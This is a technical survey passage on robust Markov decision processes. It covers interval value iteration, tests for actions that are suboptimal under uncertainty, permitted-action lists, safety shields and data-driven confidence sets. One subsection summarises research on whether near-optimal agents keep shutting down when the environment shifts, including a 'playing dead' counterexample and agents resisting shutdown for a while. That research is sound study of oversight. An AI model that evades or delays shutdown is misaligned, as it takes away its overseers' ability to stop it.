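The calculations behind the test go back to work on bounded-parameter MDPs, in which each transition probability and reward lies in a known interval. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, used these MDPs to shrink large problems by grouping states that behave almost alike into blocks and treating each block as a single state. States in the same block have slightly different transition probabilities, so the probability of moving from one block to another becomes an interval. These intervals come from merging states, so they would be needed even if every probability in the original process were known exactly.

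One model in such a family has the lowest optimal value in every state, and another has the highest. Dean and colleagues use their optimal values as bounds on the optimal value of the original process. The bounds apply even though the original process is generally not in the family, since its states are not the blocks. So if the optimistic-value test rules out an action in a block, that action is suboptimal in every original state in the block.

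Givan and colleagues compute such bounds with interval value iteration, which stores a lower and an upper value for each state. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, restate the method. Each round does the following in every state:

1. For each action, find the lowest expected value that the intervals allow, using the lower values of the next states, and the highest, using their upper values. The two results form the action's interval.
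2. Pick the action with the best interval. The optimistic version compares upper ends and uses lower ends to break ties. The pessimistic version compares lower ends and uses upper ends to break ties.
3. Store that action's interval as the state's new lower and upper values.

In the start state of the three-action process, the intervals are 5 to 5 for Safe, 3.6 to 7.2 for Risky and 0.9 to 2.7 for Poor. The optimistic version picks Risky and stores 3.6 to 7.2, while the pessimistic version picks Safe and stores 5 to 5. The optimal value ranges from 5 to 7.2 over the plausible models, which matches neither stored interval. The test needs both versions because the pessimistic one gives the lower end of this range and the optimistic one gives the upper end. *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines them separately, as pessimistic and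 optimistic value iteration.

Using only the pessimistic run can rule out an optimal action. Suppose an earlier state offers two actions. Enter leads to the three-action choice, and Leave gives a reward of 5 and ends the process. The pessimistic run assumes that the decision maker will choose Safe after Enter. It therefore gives Enter a value of exactly 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, even at the upper end, which makes Enter appear worse than Leave in every model. But if p is 0.8, the decision maker can choose Risky after Enter, and Enter is worth 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48. Enter is robustly suboptimal, but it is the best action whenever p is above about 0.62.

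The name "interval value iteration" can also be misleading. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), it refers to a method that keeps a lower and an upper value for each state, starting from 0 and 1 where the outcome is undecided. Both calculations assume that nature is adversarial, so the two values bracket the robust value but do not bound the values under more favourable models. The upper value can help to show that an action is robustly suboptimal, but not that it is suboptimal in every plausible model.

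With discounting, interval value iteration converges for the same reason as robust value iteration, and for a fixed discount factor it needs only a polynomial number of rounds. Wu and Koutsoukos extend the method to undiscounted problems where the aim is to reach a target state. The update is not always a contraction in these problems, but they prove that the method still converges.

In *Parameter Imprecision in Finite State, Finite Action Dynamic Programs* (1986), White and Eldeib looked for every strategy that is optimal for some value of an unknown parameter. An action that none of these strategies takes is suboptimal in every model. They applied the method to decision processes with uncertain rewards, where each policy's value changes linearly with the parameter, so linear inequalities describe the parameter values for which a policy is optimal. Uncertain transition probabilities are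 harder to handle because they enter the formula V^π = (I − γL)⁻¹r^π through the inverse matrix. In their 1994 paper, *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, White and Eldeib looked instead for a strategy with the best worst case.

### Where the test is too weak

The optimistic-value test can fail to rule out an action that is worse than another in every model. Suppose two actions give rewards of p and p − 0.1, where p is the same unknown number between 0.4 and 0.8. The second action is always worse by 0.1, but its optimistic value is 0.7 and the first action guarantees only 0.4, so the test doesn't rule it out. This happens because the test compares the second action at p = 0.8 with the first at p = 0.4, even though p has a single value in each model.

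Comparing value ranges can fail to rule out an action that is suboptimal in every plausible model, even when the plausible set is rectangular by state-action pair, because different actions can lead to the same uncertain future. For example, suppose the machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, with a breaking probability between 0 and 1% and γ = 0.99, and the decision maker can either start it or waste 10 and then start it. Starting it is worth about 50 to 99, and wasting 10 first is worth about 40 to 89. These ranges overlap, so the test doesn't rule out wasting 10, even though doing so is worse by 10 in every plausible model. Such ranges tend to be wider when the horizon is longer.

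A better test compares the two actions within the same model. The optimal values in any plausible model lie between V_rob and V_best. Action a is therefore suboptimal in every plausible model if some other action b satisfies

Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ] < Σ p̃(s′) [ r(s, b, s′) + γv(s′) ]

for every p in U(s, a), every p̃ in U(s, b) and every v between V_rob and V_best. Both sides use the same v. In the machine example, both actions lead to the same next state, so its value cancels and leaves a difference of 10. The price is more computation, because the test has to consider pairs of actions and search over v as well as the transitions.

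This improved test still lets the two actions' transitions vary separately, so it can miss a link between them. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ. If ξ is between 0.01 and 0.5, the first action is worse in every model. But if the probabilities are treated as independent, the first can be 0.5 while the second is 0.02, which makes the first action look better. In the paper's own version, ξ can also be 0. The two actions tie in that model, so the first is optimal there and the strict definition does not rule it out.

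*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses a test that takes little computation and a second, more precise one. The goal is to improve an existing policy using a fixed dataset, and removing actions that no optimal policy takes reduces the amount of data needed. The first test requires knowing only which next states are possible. It assumes that the best or the worst of these always occurs, which gives upper and lower bounds on an action's value for any transition probabilities. In the three-action process, these bounds are 0 to 9 for both Risky and Poor, so the test would keep Poor, which the limit on q rules out.

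Engelen, Pérez and Suilen's more precise test uses the formulas for the transition probabilities, including any parameters that several actions share. A solver searches for parameter values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. This test can remove more actions but takes more computation. They report that their methods together reduce the data needed by several orders of magnitude. Part of this reduction comes from pooling observations of transitions that follow the same formula.

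### Choice rules for sets of probabilities

Decision theorists have studied the same question for single choices. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. The decision maker picks one of six gambles:

| Decision | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Expected gain over the plausible models |
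|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Three of the rules discard bad choices and may leave several. Maximin selects the single choice that does best in the worst case, and maximax selects the one that does best in the best case.

| Rule | Keeps a choice if | Three-action process | Coin |
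|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | Its best case is at least as good as every other choice's worst case | Safe, Risky | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Maximality | No other choice is better in every model | Safe, Risky | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| E-admissibility | It is optimal in at least one model | Safe, Risky | 1, 2, 3 |
| Maximin | Its worst case is the best | Safe | 5 |
| Maximax | Its best case is the best | Risky | 2 |

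For a single choice, interval dominance is the optimistic-value test, and a choice is suboptimal in every plausible model exactly when it isn't E-admissible. The first three rules agree on the three-action process, because Safe has a fixed value and Poor is far below it. The coin separates them:

- Interval dominance discards only decision 4, whose best case of 2.30 is below the guaranteed 2.35 of decision 5.
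- Maximality also discards decision 6. Its range overlaps with that of decision 1, but decision 1 is better by at least 0.02 in every model.
- E-admissibility also discards decision 5. No single alternative beats it everywhere, but for each chance of heads at least one of decisions 1, 2 and 3 has an expected gain of 2.40 or more.

Troffaes proves that E-admissible choices are always maximal and that maximal choices always survive interval dominance. The stricter rules require more computation. With n choices, interval dominance requires 2n best-case and worst-case calculations (12 for the six gambles), while maximality requires n² − n (30 for the six gambles). E-admissibility requires n linear programs, each with additional constraints for the competing choices. Troffaes therefore suggests interval dominance as a first filter, since it never discards a choice that the stricter rules would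 keep.

For problems with several steps, Troffaes prefers the stricter rules because dynamic programming doesn't work with interval dominance. The difficulty arises when the rule compares whole policies, because uncertainty about one part of a process widens every policy's range of values and can hide a clear mistake in another part. The optimistic-value test avoids this by comparing actions from the state where the choice arises. It uses dynamic programming only to compute upper and lower bounds, which are valid regardless of which policies interval dominance would keep.

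### When the best guaranteed action is never optimal

Decision 5 has the best worst case of the six gambles, but it is suboptimal in every plausible model. The coin-guessing game from the previous section shows the same conflict with two plausible models and simpler numbers.

| Choice | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
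| Pass | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Guess at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pass has the best guarantee of the three single actions, but it is optimal in neither model because the correct guess always yields 1. The optimistic-value test cannot rule out Pass using single actions, since none of them guarantees more than 0.4.

If the decision maker may randomise, the test now rules out Pass, because the random guess guarantees more than Pass's optimistic value. It also rules out decision 5. Troffaes notes that choosing decision 2 with probability 20% and decision 3 with probability 80% is better than decision 5, and this mixture has an expected gain of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when randomising is allowed.

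Treating the payoffs as independent adds models to the set, including one where both guesses fail. Pass is optimal in that model, so it is no longer ruled out. Buffet and Aberdeen describe a similar case, in which a player shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives left with an unknown probability. If that probability can differ for each shot, the worst case is a goalkeeper who always dives toward the ball. They call this unrealistic but accept it because the policy's guarantee still holds.

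Enlarging the set is also safe when showing that an action is suboptimal in every plausible model, because the larger set includes every model in the original. However, fewer actions meet this condition in the larger set, as Pass illustrates. By contrast, an action can be robustly suboptimal for the larger set but not for the original, as the earlier example with Left and Right showed.

An action can be worth taking even if it is suboptimal in every plausible model. If the reward for Pass were 0.6, Pass would still be worse than the correct guess in each model, but always passing would be the only robust optimal policy. Pass would be suboptimal in every model because the set contains only the two extreme models. If the coin could have any chance of landing heads, Pass would be optimal whenever that chance was between 0.4 and 0.6. Troffaes's sets contain all weighted averages of the extreme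 models, so E-admissibility in that sense would keep Pass.

Gathering information raises the same problem. Suppose the decision maker can look at the coin before guessing, at a loss of 0.1 in reward. Ignoring discounting, looking and then guessing earns 0.9 in both models, a better guarantee than any other option. But looking is suboptimal in both models, because someone who already knew the model would guess at once and earn 1. Information has no value when the model is known, so the definition counts as suboptimal any action that gives up reward only to learn. The optimistic-value test doesn't rule out looking, because looking's optimistic value of 0.9 is as high as the best guarantee.

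## Giving a person or a learning agent a set of permitted actions

Once a program has ruled out some actions, it can leave the choice among the rest to someone else. In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2011) consider doctors choosing treatments. Two treatments may offer almost the same chance of recovery but differ in cost or side effects that the model omits. A doctor who can weigh these differences needs a list of permitted treatments for each patient state, with a guarantee that holds whichever ones the doctor picks.

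### Why testing actions one by one fails

A list of permitted actions can allow a very poor policy even if every action on it has a near-optimal value. An action's value assumes optimal choices afterwards, but a person who may pick any listed action now may do the same at every later step. Suppose a single state always returns to itself, the best action gives a reward of 1 per step, and the list permits any action that loses at most 5% of the optimal value. At γ = 0.99 the optimal value is 100. An action that gives no reward has a value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the list permits it, yet someone who always takes it gets a total reward of 0.

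*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) reports this on Frozen Lake, the icy grid from Pérez's experiments. For tolerances below 4%, lists built this way lost more than the tolerance allowed but contained only slightly more actions than a list that stayed within it.

A stricter limit of (1 − γ)ε on each action's gap solves the problem, because the discounted gaps then add up to at most ε. At γ = 0.99, however, the limit allows each action only a hundredth of the acceptable loss, even if the person will face the choice just once.

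### Judging the whole set

Milani Fard and Pineau instead evaluate the list as a whole. Their "non-deterministic policy" Π gives each state s a non-empty set of permitted actions Π(s), without probabilities. Later papers call it a set-valued policy or a multi-strategy. Its value is the lowest return that a person can end up with while choosing from the list:

V^Π(s) = min over a in Π(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′)V^Π(s′) ]

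The model P is known here, so the worst case is only over the person's choices. Computing V^Π means solving an ordinary MDP that has only the permitted actions and in which the signs of the rewards are reversed.

Π is ε-optimal if V^Π(s) ≥ (1 − ε)V(s) in every state. Here ε is a fraction of the optimal value, whereas elsewhere in this subject it is usually an amount of return. Tang and colleagues prefer the fraction for medicine because a loss that a healthy patient can bear may be devastating for a sick one, whose value is already low. The definition makes sense only if optimal values are nonnegative.

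Whether a list of permitted actions can include an action depends on what else it contains. Suppose a person makes two choices in a row. The first gives a reward of 10 or 9, the second gives 10 or 9.5, and γ is so close to 1 that discounting doesn't matter. The best total is 20, so with ε = 0.05 the worst permitted total must be at least 19. The list can include the action that gives 9 or the one that gives 9.5, but not both, because a person who took both would get only 18.5.

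| Permitted first | Permitted second | Worst total | ε-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 9.5 | 19.5 | Yes |
| 10, 9 | 10 | 19 | Yes |
| 10, 9 | 10, 9.5 | 18.5 | No |

The lists in the first two rows are both ε-optimal, but their union is not. Each is non-augmentable, meaning that adding any other action would break the limit. A problem can have many non-augmentable lists, so "all the nearly optimal actions" doesn't describe a single set.

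The conservative set is unique. It permits an action if

r(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ P(s, a, s′)V(s′) ≥ (1 − ε)V(s)

This test assumes that later choices will lose the full fraction ε, so it can check each action separately. In the example, it gives the first row. Rearranging the inequality shows that an action may lose at most ε/(1 − ε) times its own immediate reward. If rewards come only at the end of a process, the test permits only optimal actions before then. On Frozen Lake, where most of the reward comes at the goal, Tang and colleagues found that the conservative set contained no alternatives.

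### Finding a large set

Milani Fard and Pineau looked for the ε-optimal list with the most actions. They suspected that the problem is NP-complete but had no proof. One of their methods is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has a variable for each state-action pair, equal to 1 if the list permits the action and 0 if not. The constraints require at least one action per state and a worst-case value of at least (1 − ε)V(s).

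Their other method searches by starting from the conservative set and adding one action at a time. Adding actions never raises the worst-case value, so the search abandons a list as soon as the list breaks the limit. The largest list can leave out part of the conservative set, although Milani Fard and Pineau believed it always includes the whole set. Suppose three first actions give a reward of 9 in the example above. The search starts from the first row, cannot add anything, and returns three permitted actions. Permitting all four first actions and only the best second action gives five.

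Tang and colleagues learn the list from experience, without a model. Their rule keeps an action if its value is at least (1 − ε)V(s) when the person's later choices come from the same list. If no state can recur and rewards are nonnegative, exactly one list satisfies the rule, and working backwards from the end finds it.

When a person can return to an earlier choice, there may be no list that permits exactly the actions that are acceptable if the person follows the list afterwards. Suppose a person can finish and earn 1, or step back and return to the same choice two steps later. With γ = 0.9, stepping back once and then finishing is worth 0.81, which is acceptable for ε = 0.2 because it is within 0.2 of the best value, 1. If the list leaves out stepping back, a person who steps back once must then finish, so stepping back is acceptable and should be added. But once it is added, the person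 can step back forever and earn nothing, so it should be removed.

### Experiments with patient data and with people

Milani Fard and Pineau tried the search on data from a trial of depression treatments with over 4,000 patients. Each state consisted of the treatment step (up to four) and one of four symptom levels. For the second step, the search listed one treatment per symptom level at ε = 0. Across the four levels, it listed a total of 5 treatments at ε = 0.01, 8 at 0.015 and 11 at 0.02. The running time rose from 1.4 to 118.7 seconds. The mixed-integer program could not handle this problem, which had 304 state-action pairs.

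Tang and colleagues used hospital records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With a tolerance of 5%, half of the 750 states had more than one permitted combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Two statistical estimates of the return were 84.3 and 89.7 for choices from the lists of permitted combinations, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for the single best policy. The return for the doctors' actual decisions was 73.1. These figures come from past records and don't measure the worst permitted choices. In some lists, very high doses counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were too ill for treatment to matter, but the 750 states may also omit something doctors use to set the dose.

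Milani Fard and Pineau also tested whether lists help people. Players had ten clicks to find Wikipedia pages containing a target word. Some saw highlighted words from a list with ε = 0.1.

| Target word | Hits, computer alone | Hits, people alone | Hits, people with hints | p-value for the effect of hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
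| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

The hints clearly helped for three words, and people with hints also beat the computer. For "animal", the computer's policy did much worse than an unaided person, so its suggestions could add little.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, restricted people's choices instead of giving them hints. In their game, 1,600 participants fought a forest fire by choosing which burning tile to put out. An AI agent scored the tiles from 0 to 1, and participants could choose only tiles that scored within about ε of the best. With the best ε, around 0.1, they did 30% better than people without restrictions and 2.3% better than the AI agent alone. The permitted sets of tiles had no worst-case guarantee, because the system tested each tile separately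 and the researchers chose ε for its average result.

### Permitted sets for a plausible set of models

Milani Fard and Pineau left model uncertainty to future work, for which they had in mind a different kind of list, one that almost surely includes the best action. In the three-action process, that list would contain Safe and Risky, since each is optimal in some plausible model. It helps someone who can tell which of the two is better, but anyone who can't may end up with only 3.6. A list that protects every user has to guarantee the result of its worst choice.

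If the plausible set is rectangular by state-action pair, the worst case for such a list is

V^Π(s) = min over a in Π(s) of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV^Π(s′) ]

The person and nature now act as a single opponent. If V^Π is within ε of the robust value in every state, then every policy that uses only listed actions is ε-robust optimal in every state, even if it randomises or depends on the past. For ε = 0.5, the list in the three-action process can contain only Safe. A policy that plays Risky 20% of the time is also 0.5-robust optimal, but a list that includes Risky would also allow a policy to play it every time.

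*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) computes the largest list of permitted actions for models with interval probabilities. It builds on *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), which did this for known models. The list has to meet a fixed requirement, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.65, rather than come close to the optimum. In the 2025 paper's example, a robot can take a fast action that reaches the goal with probability 0.78, or a slower one that it must use twice. If each probability may be off by 0.1, the list contains only the fast action. Reducing the error to 0.05 or the requirement to 0.6 adds the slower one.

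On four types of test problem, the lists kept between 67% and almost 100% of the actions in states that offered a choice, compared with 24% to 50% for a single policy. The number of actions kept depends on how strict the requirement is. The requirement applies only from the start state, so a list can include poor actions in states that the process rarely reaches. The computation took seconds for some problems with over 100,000 states, but more than 40 minutes for one with 567 states.

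### Shields for learning agents

A learning agent tries actions, including harmful ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) therefore places a program called a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step or replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses.

Most shields require known transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed one for plausible sets that are rectangular by state-action pair. It enforces a limit on the probability of ever breaking a safety rule, under the worst plausible transitions. The shield works with a violation budget:

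1. For each state, robust value iteration finds the lowest violation probability that the agent can guarantee from there.
2. The agent starts with a budget equal to the limit, say 0.1.
3. At each step, the agent proposes an action and a budget for every possible next state. Each budget must be at least the probability from step 1.
4. The shield accepts the proposal if the expected next budget, under the worst plausible transition, is no larger than the current one.

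Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.1 and a shortcut leads to ice with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise to dry ground. The lowest violation probability that the agent can guarantee is 0.3 from the ice and zero from dry ground. The shortcut therefore needs a budget of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the shield allows it. The agent can keep the rest for later steps, for example by giving dry ground a budget of 0.05. Another shortcut, with up to a 0.5 chance of ice, needs 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the alternative is free of risk, the shield lets the agent take this shortcut with probability at most 2/3, a limit that a list of permitted actions cannot express.

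The limit holds because the budget must be 1 once the agent has broken the rule. The expected budget never rises above its starting level, so the probability of a violation is at most the starting budget.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is "sound and optimal". Sound means that every policy it accepts respects the limit in every plausible model. Optimal means that the shield costs the agent no return: for every policy that respects the limit in all plausible models, the shield accepts one that earns at least as much in each of them. This requires exact probabilities in step 1. If they are too high by at most e, and the limit exceeds the starting state's probability by m, the loss is at most

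2Z/(1 − γ) × e/(e + m)

where Z is the largest reward in absolute value. With e = 0.001, m = 0.049, Z = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.4. The comparison leaves out policies that are safe in the true model but not in some other plausible one, so a large plausible set can still cost the agent a lot.

"Optimal" here describes the shield, and the actions it allows can be poor. Suppose that in the three-action process Risky causes an accident with a probability of up to 5%, the other actions are harmless, and the limit is 1%. The shield stops the agent from playing Risky more than 20% of the time, even if p is 0.8 and Risky has the highest return. It always allows Poor, which is suboptimal in every plausible model. The actions the shield bars also depend on how much budget remains, while an action's robust gap does not depend on what happened before. The fact that a shield bars an action is therefore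 not evidence that the action is suboptimal.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pacman, using plausible sets learned from 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shield met the safety limit wherever it could be built. With very few samples, it sometimes couldn't be built because the plausible set was too large for any policy to meet the limit, as in the slippery version of Pacman. With more data, its rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true model. A shield that used only the nominal model often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit with small and moderate samples. Each safety rate came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the experiments are only a rough check of the guarantee, which comes from the proof.

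### Near-optimal policies and shutdown

If every near-optimal policy behaves a certain way, a near-optimal agent will too, even without a list of permitted actions or a shield. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study this for shutdown, which they model as a set of states the agent cannot leave. They ask whether an agent that shuts down in one model also does so in a similar one, for example when developers test it in one environment and deploy it in another.

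Under their measure of similarity, two states are close if each action gives similar rewards in both and has similar probabilities of leading to states that are themselves close. Two models are close if every state in either has a close counterpart in the other.

Suppose that in the original model every policy within ε of optimal in every state reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. Gunter and colleagues prove that there is then a distance δ such that, in any model less than δ from the original, every policy within ε/2 of optimal for that model reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. The result requires that no other state in the new model is within √δ of the shutdown states.

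Gunter and colleagues give a counterexample that shows why isolation matters. They add a state that imitates shutdown and redirect every transition that used to lead to the real shutdown state to the imitation. In the imitation, one action earns a tiny reward and has a tiny chance of returning the agent to normal operation. The new model can be arbitrarily close to the original, but near-optimal policies never shut down, which they call "playing dead". In this construction, though, no policy can reach the real shutdown state, so the agent isn't choosing to avoid it.

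The theorem has other limits. The distance δ may be too small to be useful, and an agent may resist shutdown for a while before accepting it. The average number of steps can also be low for a trivial reason. If every action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the process, every policy shuts down within 1,000 steps on average.

The theorem may also fail to cover robust policies, because it applies only to policies that are near-optimal for the model in which they act. If the plausible set is rectangular by state-action pair, a policy that is ε/2-robust optimal in every state is within ε/2 of optimal in the worst-case model P_low, so the theorem can apply to its behaviour there. But its regret in the true model may be larger than ε/2, and then the theorem doesn't limit how long the policy takes to shut down.

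Gunter and colleagues also prove a result for a fixed policy, such as a language model, that need not be near-optimal and whose inputs change slightly between testing and deployment. The states are points in the space of the model's internal representations, and the policy's action probabilities must change smoothly from point to point. The result limits how fast the probability of not shutting down can grow as the states and transition probabilities shift, although the shifts it allows may again be too small to be practical.

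## Building the plausible set from data and sampling enough

Every guarantee about the true model depends on the plausible set containing it. How to build the set depends on why the true model is unknown. If the process stays the same and the only problem is scarce data, the set is a confidence region around the estimated transition probabilities. It shrinks as observations accumulate, and with unlimited data it contains only the true model.

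The process may also change between training and use. A robot trained in a simulator will encounter friction and sensor noise slightly different from those simulated, and more simulated data won't correct this. The set is then a fixed neighbourhood of the simulator's model, and someone must choose its radius ρ by judging how large the difference could be.

Both problems can occur together. Suppose that, at each state-action pair, the process in use is within total variation distance ρ of the training process, and the estimate is within τ of the training process. Then a set of radius ρ + τ around the estimate contains the process in use. More data from the training process reduces τ but not ρ.

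### A confidence region from counts

If an action has S possible next states and we observe n independent outcomes, the estimate p̂ gives each next state its observed frequency. The L1 distance between p̂ and the true distribution p is the sum of the absolute errors. This equals twice the largest amount by which p̂ overstates the probability of any group of next states, since the worst group contains exactly the states whose estimated probabilities are too high.

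For a fixed group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits the probability of an overstatement of x/2 or more to exp(−nx²/2). There are 2^S groups, and the probability that at least one of them has such an error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

Pr[ ‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ x ] ≤ 2^S exp(−nx²/2)

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, trace this kind of bound to a 2003 report by Weissman and colleagues. The plausible set contains the true model only if the region for every state-action pair contains the true distribution. With A actions per state there are SA pairs, so each region may fail with probability at most δ/(SA). Setting the right-hand side equal to this and solving for x gives the radius

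x = √( (2/n) × ln(SA × 2^S / δ) )

With three states, two actions, 200 observations per pair and δ = 0.05, the radius is √(0.01 × ln 960), or about 0.26. Nature can move half of this, about 0.13 of probability, from the best next state to the worst. In the earlier example with next states worth 0, 5 and 10 and estimated probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, this lowers the expected value from 6.5 to about 5.2.

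Greater confidence takes little extra data, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the radius from 0.26 to 0.33. Halving the radius, however, requires four times as many observations. The radius also grows substantially with the number of states. With 100 states and ten actions, 200 observations per pair give a radius of 0.89, and reducing it to 0.26 takes about 2,300 per pair.

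Most of this growth comes from the 2^S groups. Petrik and Russell show that if the ranking of the next states by value is known, only the groups made up of the best k states matter, and there are S of these. The term 2^S then becomes S, and the radius in the larger problem falls from 0.89 to 0.38. But the ranking is rarely known, and Petrik and Russell use this result mainly to show how loose the general bound is.

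Ramani (2023), in *Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets*, proves that if the radii of the ambiguity sets shrink to zero as observations accumulate, the robust value and the true return of the robust optimal policy both converge to the optimal value in the true model. Both results hold for several distance measures, including total variation.

Ramani also finds that, in the family of sets studied, those that are rectangular by state-action pair are the least conservative when all must meet the same finite-sample guarantee. This complicates the case for sets that are rectangular only by state, which Ho and colleagues prefer partly because a single bound limits the total deviation across all the actions in a state. Suppose the data guarantee only that the transition distribution for each of two actions is within r of its estimate. The deviations can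 add up to 2r, so the shared bound has to be 2r, and the set then includes models in which one action's distribution deviates by the full 2r. A set with a separate bound of r for each action excludes those models, so it is smaller, and it has the same guarantee.

### Smaller sets from a prior

The radius above holds for any true distribution, so it is larger than most distributions require. Petrik and Russell get smaller sets from a Bayesian model, which combines a prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution over transition probabilities. Their first method draws many samples from the posterior, measures the L1 distance of each from the posterior mean, and picks the smallest radius that leaves out at most a fraction δ/(SA) of the samples.

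The second method, RSVF, computes a lower bound on a policy's return using a set that need not contain the true model. At each state-action pair, the worst distribution in the set only has to give an expected next value no higher than the true one. For a fixed value function v, RSVF computes the expected next value under each posterior sample and takes the δ/(SA) quantile of the results. A set containing a single distribution with this expected value is sufficient for v.

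Because v and the set depend on each other, RSVF starts with one value function, builds a set that is safe for it, solves the robust MDP and adds the new value function to its list. It repeats this until the set is also safe for the latest solution. Because the loop may never end, the program can fall back on the first method for the pairs where the set is still not safe.

The figures below come from applying these methods to the example with next states worth 0, 5 and 10. They assume 40, 60 and 100 observations of the three states, respectively, and a flat prior. The two Bayesian rows use a normal approximation.

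| Method | Plausible set | Worst-case expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | One distribution, no guarantee | 6.5 |
| Bound for any distribution | L1 radius 0.26 | 5.2 |
| Posterior distances | L1 radius about 0.19 | 5.5 |
| RSVF with a known value function | One distribution, chosen for safety | 5.8 |

In one experiment, Petrik and Russell tested a single transition to one of five states, worth 1 to 5, with 200 simulated datasets of each size. They required 95% confidence, so about 5% of the lower bounds should have been too high. The share was 5% for RSVF but 0% for the general bound and for the posterior distances, which suggests that those two were too cautious. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem with several steps, RSVF gave clearly tighter bounds than the other methods, but it was still more cautious than necessary, since none of its bounds was too high in 100 repetitions.

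The Bayesian guarantee fixes the data and treats the true model as random, so it is only as reliable as the prior, whereas the earlier guarantee fixes the true model and treats the data as random. Because RSVF's set need not contain the true model, an action that is suboptimal in every model in the set may still be optimal in the true one. Only the lower bound on the computed policy's return still applies to the true model.

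### Ruling out actions while collecting data

A program can use a confidence region to repeat the optimistic-value test as data come in and the bounds tighten. The method of Even-Dar and colleagues drops an action once the upper estimate of its value falls below another action's lower estimate. If the estimates all hold at once with probability 1 − δ, the eliminations are all correct with at least that probability.

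A program that checks after every observation needs estimates that hold at every sample size. For K unknown success probabilities, one suitable margin after n trials of each is

c(n) = √( ln(2Kn(n + 1)/δ) / (2n) )

Each estimate may fail with probability at most δ/(Kn(n + 1)) after n trials, and these failure probabilities add up to δ over all n and all K estimated probabilities.

Suppose the true probabilities in the three-action process are p = 0.6 for Risky and q = 0.2 for Poor, and the program starts with no limits on either. Safe is worth exactly 5. With δ = 0.05, the program drops Poor after at most about 240 trials, as long as the estimates hold. Dropping Safe can take about 25,000 trials, because Safe is worth only 0.4 less than Risky, while Poor is worth 3.2 less than Safe. The error of an average shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of trials grows as one over the gap squared. A gap eight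 times smaller takes 64 times as many trials, and the logarithm raises this to about 100.

When a process has many steps, errors in the transition probabilities also affect the values of the next states. Two models in a confidence region of L1 radius r differ by at most r in total variation distance. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimistic and worst-case values are then each within γr/(1 − γ)² of the true ones, by the same reasoning as for a true model slightly outside the set. An action that loses Δ in the true model is therefore certain to go once r is below Δ(1 − γ)²/(2γ). Putting this into the formula for the radius gives

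n = 8γ² ln(SA × 2^S / δ) / (Δ²(1 − γ)⁴)

With six state-action pairs, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 1, this is about 445,000 observations per pair. Most problems need far fewer, because this figure is for the worst case, in which the errors at every step add up as badly as possible.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on the gap, but the gap that matters is not always the action's own. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs*, study processes with deterministic transitions, noisy rewards and a fixed number of steps. They define an action's return gap as the best return from the start minus the best return of any policy that takes the action at that point. If the noise in each reward has variance σ², an algorithm that finds an ε-optimal policy with probability 1 − δ must try a suboptimal action, on average, at least

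σ² ln(1/(4δ)) / (4 max(return gap, ε)²)

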